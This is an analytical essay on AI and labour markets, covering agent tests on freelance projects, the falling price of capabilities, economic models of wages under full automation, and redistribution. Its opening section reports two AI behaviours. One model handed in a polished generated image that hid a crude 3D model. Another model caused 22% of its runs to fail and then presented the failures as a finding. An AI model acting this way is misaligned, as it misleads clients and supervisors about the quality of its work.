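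Checking the work is also difficult. GPT-5.5 handed in an attractive picture of a bathroom that it had made with an image generator, but its 3D model was crude and misshapen. A client would have had to open the model to notice. The Center for AI Safety tried using an AI judge, which accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human judges accepted about 6%. For the average project, hiring a freelancer was probably still cheaper in mid-2026. But a client who knew which projects Fable 5 could handle would pay at most $150 plus the cost of checking, compared with $600 for a freelancer.

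The results count against a simple half-life model, because agents did no worse on projects that had taken the freelancers longer. Agents could not do some jobs that are quick for people, such as transcribing music, but needed only minutes to finish some digital art and coding jobs that would take a person hours.

Epoch AI found a similar gap when it tested models on its own staff's work. The best two models met 65% of the criteria its employees have to meet, but *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that a manager would have rejected or revised every piece of work. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set an output limit so low that 22% of runs could not return an answer, then presented the failures as a discovery about the models. A supervisor needs expertise and time to catch a mistake like that. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*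 (Hong, 2026) reported that none of six models met Epoch's standard. But Epoch had already removed one task, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 usually got it right on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that work.

### Old abilities and new ones

That chart task matters for costs because an ability usually becomes much cheaper once some model has it. Roodman and Bye (2026) found in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games fell about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, o3 scored 75% on a set of PhD-level science questions at a cost of 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did it for 0.04 cents a question.

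The cost of reaching a given score falls fastest just after a model first reaches it, by about 75-fold a year, and the rate slows to 4.7-fold a year two years later. *The Price of Progress* (2025) instead estimates a fall of five- to tenfold a year, and cites research that found about 24-fold a year on one mathematics test and threefold on another.

If whole jobs followed the same pattern, a high initial price would not protect workers for long. Suppose the first drop-in AI worker cost ten times a human wage. If its price fell 13-fold a year, it would match the wage in 11 months. If the price fell 4.7-fold a year, it would take 18 months. At the slower rate, even a worker that started at 100 times the wage would match it in about three years. This is a stronger argument for premise 3 than the H100 calculation because it does not depend on having the right figure for the brain. Its weakness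 is that the price declines were measured on tests rather than jobs. A commenter on Roodman and Bye's article pointed out that real work also involves retries and a person who signs off on the result, and expected those costs to fall much more slowly.

The newest abilities, however, can cost more. *The Price of Progress* found that much of the progress on tests came from models that cost more to run. The Remote Labor Index testers had to raise their spending limit from $50 to $150 per project for Fable 5 because its tokens cost more. In November 2026, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues wrote in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that the price of Fable 5.2 was not justified for many tasks. An employer does not need the newest model for work that an older one does well, so the falling price applies to that work. But in fields where firms compete on quality, such as trading or law, a firm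 may have to keep buying the newest model because its rivals do.

Prices might also be misleading if AI companies sell below cost, an objection that another commenter, Nils Lehr, raised to Roodman and Bye. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, by Epoch AI's estimate, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. But these totals include training and research, so they don't show whether Anthropic loses money when a customer runs Claude. Subsidies could not explain most of the fall in prices. Even if OpenAI had charged the full cost for o3 and only half the cost for GPT-5.6 Luna, the cost of answering a science question would still have fallen more than 350-fold.

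## Whether cheap AI labour would push wages down and leave people poorer

Machines have replaced workers for two centuries while average pay has risen. Barnett (2025) argues in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* that full automation would eventually end this pattern, because AI workers would multiply until each worker, human or artificial, had too little land and equipment to be productive.

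### Barnett's production function

Barnett starts from the Cobb-Douglas production function, a standard model that relates an economy's output *Y* to its labour *L* and its capital *K*, such as machinery and roads:

Y = A · L^a · K^b

*A* is the level of technology, and the exponents *a* and *b* set how strongly output responds to labour and capital. In a competitive market, the wage equals the marginal product of labour, the extra output from one more unit of labour. This is the derivative of *Y* with respect to *L*:

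wage = a · A · L^(a−1) · K^b

Since *a* is less than 1, the exponent on *L* is negative, so adding labour lowers the wage unless capital or technology also grows. An AI that can do everything a worker does counts as labour here, so adding a billion of them would affect wages much as adding a billion immigrants who brought no tools would.

If *a* and *b* add up to 1, doubling both labour and capital doubles output and leaves the wage unchanged. Barnett expects the sum to be less than 1 in the long run, because production also needs things that investment cannot increase, such as land. Suppose *a* is 0.6, *b* is 0.3, and land accounts for the remaining 0.1.

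| Change | Output | Wage |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times the labour | 4 times | −60% |
| 10 times the labour and capital | 8 times | −21% |
| 10 times the labour and capital, technology doubled | 16 times | +59% |

The first case could arise soon after full automation, because the world's computing capacity doubles every few years, while doubling the American railway network would be an enormous task. But AI workers could also build infrastructure and do research, so Barnett thinks wages may well rise at first, as in the third case. He expects wages to fall later, when innovation slows and the number of AI workers keeps growing.

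In this example, land scarcity puts only weak downward pressure on wages. A 26% improvement in technology is enough to hold wages steady when labour and capital grow tenfold, and a doubling is enough when they grow a thousandfold. Land would matter more if its share of income rose as it became scarce, but the Cobb-Douglas function holds that share constant. Barnett argues that innovation must eventually slow, because growth of even 1% a year for 30,000 years would multiply productivity by about 10^129, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. His argument is persuasive over that timescale, but it gives little indication of whether innovation will slow in the next hundred years.

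Before the Industrial Revolution, wages could not stay below the subsistence wage, the least a person can live on. When they fell below it, workers starved, labour became scarce and pay recovered. AI workers would remove this lower limit, because they could keep working for whatever covered their upkeep, mainly energy. Barnett expects an AI to produce more than a person from the same energy, since it does not get tired or lose concentration. He imagines demand for data centres pushing up the price of land until a person's wage no longer buys enough food.

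He puts the chance that wages fall below subsistence at about one in three by 2045 and two in three by 2125. These odds allow for laws that protect human workers, customers who prefer people, and reluctance to let AI manage things. The 2045 figure seems high for someone who expects wages to hold up for many years after AI workers become widespread. For wages to fall that far by 2045, full automation would have to come early, and the supply of equipment would probably have to fall far behind the number of AI workers.

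### Comparative advantage

Many economists would object that people can find work even if AI is better at everything, because of comparative advantage. A producer has a comparative advantage in a good if it gives up less of other goods to make it than other producers would. In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, the economics blogger Noah Smith (2024) gives the example of an investor who employs a secretary even though he types faster, because his time is worth more spent on deals.

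Smith applies this to computing, which will always be limited. Suppose one unit of computing can produce $1,000 of value an hour doing a doctor's work or $2,000 doing an electrical engineer's, while a human doctor produces $200. Using the computing for medicine would give up $2,000 to gain $1,000, so the human doctor keeps her job. Smith argues that cheaper and more plentiful computing would not change this. A richer society would find more valuable uses for AI, and that demand would keep AI too expensive for the least valuable uses. Such a society could also afford to pay people more.

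Barnett replies that comparative advantage guarantees gains from trade but not a living wage. Smith's example can illustrate this. Suppose computing became so plentiful that an hour of it cost $10. If the AI does in one hour what the doctor does in five, she can charge no more than $2 an hour. She still has a comparative advantage in medicine, but she cannot live on that wage. The dispute is therefore about whether new uses for computing will appear fast enough to keep it expensive.

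Smith recognises that people could lose out to AI as horses did to cars. Horses kept their comparative advantage in pulling things after cars arrived, but people had better uses for the land and care that horses needed. Humans and AI both need energy, so AI's owners might outbid people for it. Smith thinks the rising cost of chip factories may limit AI first. When he reposted the essay in 2026, he stressed that his optimism depends on some limit that applies to AI and not to people, and he recommended laws to stop data centres from taking too much land and energy. His view of the danger is close to Barnett's, but he is more hopeful that governments or the cost of chips will prevent it.

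### What a replaceable worker would earn

Pascual Restrepo, a Yale economist who advises Anthropic, has worked out a general version of the doctor's problem. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, assumes that computing can do all work and that its supply grows without limit. He finds that a worker's wage converges to the value of the computing that would replace her:

wage = value of a unit of computing × units needed to replace the worker

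This value is what the computing power could produce elsewhere, which may be much more than it costs. In Besiroglu's payback calculation, the chip earns a full American wage. As long as it does, a person doing the same work can earn that much too. Wages fall towards the cost of running the chip only if competition drives the chip's earnings down that far.

Restrepo also shows that total wages would be at least as high as before AI if computing and human skill were the only scarce inputs. If total wages fell below that level, a group of workers could produce more than they earned by setting up a zone without AI and working as they used to. Individual workers could still lose a lot when AI took over the last task that depended on their skill. Labour's share of total income would also approach zero, because computing would grow and the human workforce would not.

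But the workers in such a zone would need land and tools, and the proof would fail if AI's owners could outbid them for these. Restrepo acknowledges this for finite resources such as land. He adds that combined income from wages and land would still rise, which would help people who own land but not those who rent it.

In *The ambiguous effect of full automation on wages* (2025), the Stanford economist Philip Trammell starts with an economy where doubling all labour and capital doubles output. Adding machines to this economy leaves wages unchanged if machines are perfect substitutes for people, and raises wages if the two complement each other even slightly. Wages reliably fall if machines are perfect substitutes and land or another fixed resource limits output. Barnett replied that these were almost exactly his own conditions. But Trammell thinks land has only a weak effect for now, since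 natural resources receive a small share of income.

He is more worried that owners will move capital out of tools that people use and into machines that work without them. In one of his models, capital can become either robots or the equipment that robots and people use. The less capital it takes to build a robot, the lower the wage. If equipment earns a third of income, making robots ten times cheaper relative to equipment cuts the wage by about 54%. This argument supports the founders' case more than the one about land does, because it links cheap AI labour directly to low wages and does not depend on innovation stopping.

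People may also want some things, such as live music, specifically from humans. In Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), Trammell shows that even a mild preference of this kind could in theory keep labour's share of income high, because machine-made goods would become plentiful while human performers stayed scarce. He doubts this will happen, because going to a concert takes time that could be spent on machine-made entertainment, and if that entertainment became good enough, people might not go to the concert even for free. He still thinks the simplest models imply rising wages, though he does not rule out wages falling to zero.

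### Bottlenecks

Until automation is complete, the work that only people can do may be a bottleneck, limiting total output because it cannot grow as fast as other inputs. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) find that automation first raises wages and later lowers them, and that wages collapse when machines take over the last task. If enough difficult tasks always remain, wages may rise forever. Trammell disputes Korinek and Suh's estimate of how low wages would settle after full automation, because it depends on an arbitrary choice of what to hold constant.

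In the interview with Patel, Erdil asked economists who expect bottlenecks to slow growth to say which tasks AI will not do and what share of output they make up. He also asked for the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one input makes up for a shortage of another. When it is below 1, the scarce input takes a growing share of income as the other becomes abundant. He said these economists should also account for displaced workers who move into the remaining tasks, such as software engineers who take up physical work, where he expected wages to be much higher than today.

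Barnett attempted a calculation of this kind for Epoch AI. He had GPT-4o classify the tasks in a database of American occupations, and it judged that people could do 34% of them remotely. He then modelled output from remote work *R* and other work *N*, both of which start at 1:

Y = (0.34 · R^ρ + 0.66 · N^ρ)^(1/ρ), where elasticity = 1/(1 − ρ)

Barnett's pessimistic elasticity is 0.5, a figure economists use for food and other goods. Unlimited remote work would then raise output to only about 1.5 times its starting level (1/0.66). If half the displaced workers moved to other jobs, *N* would grow by 26% and output would reach 1.9 times its starting level, roughly the doubling he reports. With an elasticity of 10, output would grow more than tenfold. He considers this more likely, because American output fell by only about 9% in early 2020 although roughly a third of workers had switched to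 working from home.

Under the same formula, a bottleneck that slows growth can also raise wages. In the pessimistic case, pay for non-remote work would rise to about 2.3 times its starting level. In the optimistic case, output would grow much faster, but this pay would rise to only about 1.4 to 1.7 times its starting level if remote work grew 100-fold to 1,000-fold. These figures are only illustrative because the model leaves out capital.

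Critics of the optimistic case argue that the work that moved online in 2020 was the work best suited to it, so the pandemic is weak evidence about other work, and that government spending also supported output. They add that the elasticity may fall as remote work becomes abundant. Accounting and building firms, for example, both need some physical work, which limits their output once remote work is nearly free. In one critic's two-industry model, the elasticity started slightly above 10, but output stopped growing at about 2.3 times its starting level.

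Even an elasticity of 0.5 may be too high. At 0.25, Barnett's formula gives a rise in output of about 45%, most of it from displaced workers changing jobs. His evidence does not justify forecasting tenfold growth from automating remote work alone. These objections do not apply to full automation, when AI can also do the physical work.

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) models the period up to 2030 for the Anthropic Institute. It also uses an elasticity of 0.5, and assumes that AI affects only cognitive occupations, such as management, sales and office work. Except for the unemployment rate, the figures below compare 2030 with an economy without AI.

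| | Modest change | Substantial change | Extreme change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Wages in cognitive occupations | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Wages in other occupations | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Total income from labour | +0.6% | +1.4% | +0.5% |
| Total income from capital | +3.1% | +18.9% | +81.4% |
| Unemployment rate | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to these scenarios. They note that AI has had little visible effect on the labour market so far, which is consistent with both the modest scenario and the beginning of a more extreme one. The extreme scenario shows that the average wage can be a poor measure of how workers fare. It rises by nearly 10%, but so many people lose their jobs that total labour income barely increases, while the owners of capital earn 81% more.

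### Living without wages

The founders' fifth premise is that income from capital and transfers would more than replace wages. *Life after work* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) compares the change to the decline of child labour, when machines made families rich enough to send children to school instead of to work.

The founders' model for the future is Qatar, where migrants make up about 94% of the workforce and citizens receive most of the state's benefits. Qatari pensions start at over $5,700 a month, and early retirement begins at 50. After full automation, AI would fill the role that migrants fill in Qatar. The founders calculate that if American output and tax revenue both grew tenfold, the government could lower the retirement age to 18 and pay every adult over $150,000 a year.

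With roughly 270 million adults, that would cost about $40 trillion a year, which is more than the country's output today but only about an eighth of the output of an economy ten times as large. An economy that size could cover the cost, but collecting the money would require a different tax system, because the payroll taxes that fund Social Security would disappear along with wages. The government would have to tax capital instead, and owners could try to move it abroad. Economic Forces' *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026) examines Trammell and Patel's claim that a global progressive tax on capital is "essentially the only way to prevent inequality from growing extreme".

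The founders expect governments to redistribute the money because they have done so before. Social spending in developed countries was less than 10% of output in the early 20th century and is now 15 to 35%. The founders conclude that the rich have limited political power, since they would presumably have preferred lower taxes. Trammell suggests that governments would also have less reason to tolerate inequality. High taxes can discourage productive people from working, but robots do not need an incentive.

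But social spending grew while governments depended on their citizens to work and pay taxes. Drago, in *The Intelligence Curse*, compares a government that gets its revenue from AI to one that gets it from oil. He expects such a government to stop educating people and supporting the unemployed, because it would get no return from either. *Water Above the Ocean*, a reply to the founders, points out that people without economic value would have to rely on kind rulers or on whatever power they still had. This objection is especially awkward for the founders because they argue elsewhere that economic incentives shape society regardless of what people intend. The example of Qatar is a weak answer, because one generous monarchy does not show that governments in general would share the wealth.

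Drago's prediction also goes too far. Rich democracies already spend heavily on retired and disabled people who will never work again. These people can vote, and workers expect to grow old themselves. Full automation would remove most of the economic pressure on governments to look after their citizens, but elections could still put political pressure on them. The founders' premise therefore depends on democracy surviving after workers lose their bargaining power. The history of social spending can't show whether it would, because voters in the past were also workers.

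People with few assets would be most at risk. Barnett and colleagues think even small amounts of capital would probably pay for a comfortable retirement. Savings of $20,000 that grew tenfold and then paid 5% a year would provide $10,000 a year, enough to survive on in many countries but not to live comfortably in the United States. Someone who lost their job early might have to spend the savings before they grew. The founders accept that people who own almost nothing could "live dreary lives, and perhaps even starve", but they think this risk is quite small "at least for citizens of high-income democracies".

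Only about one person in six lives in a high-income country, and not all of those countries are democracies. Poor countries have often grown richer by selling cheap labour abroad, and cheap AI labour would undercut them. In an interview with Forethought, Trammell discusses why they might then stop catching up with rich countries. Poor countries' governments could not tax foreign AI companies without the cooperation of the countries where those companies are based, and the trend the founders rely on is redistribution within countries. In the Qatar comparison, most of the world's people would be closer to the migrants than to the citizens, but without the jobs that the migrants have.
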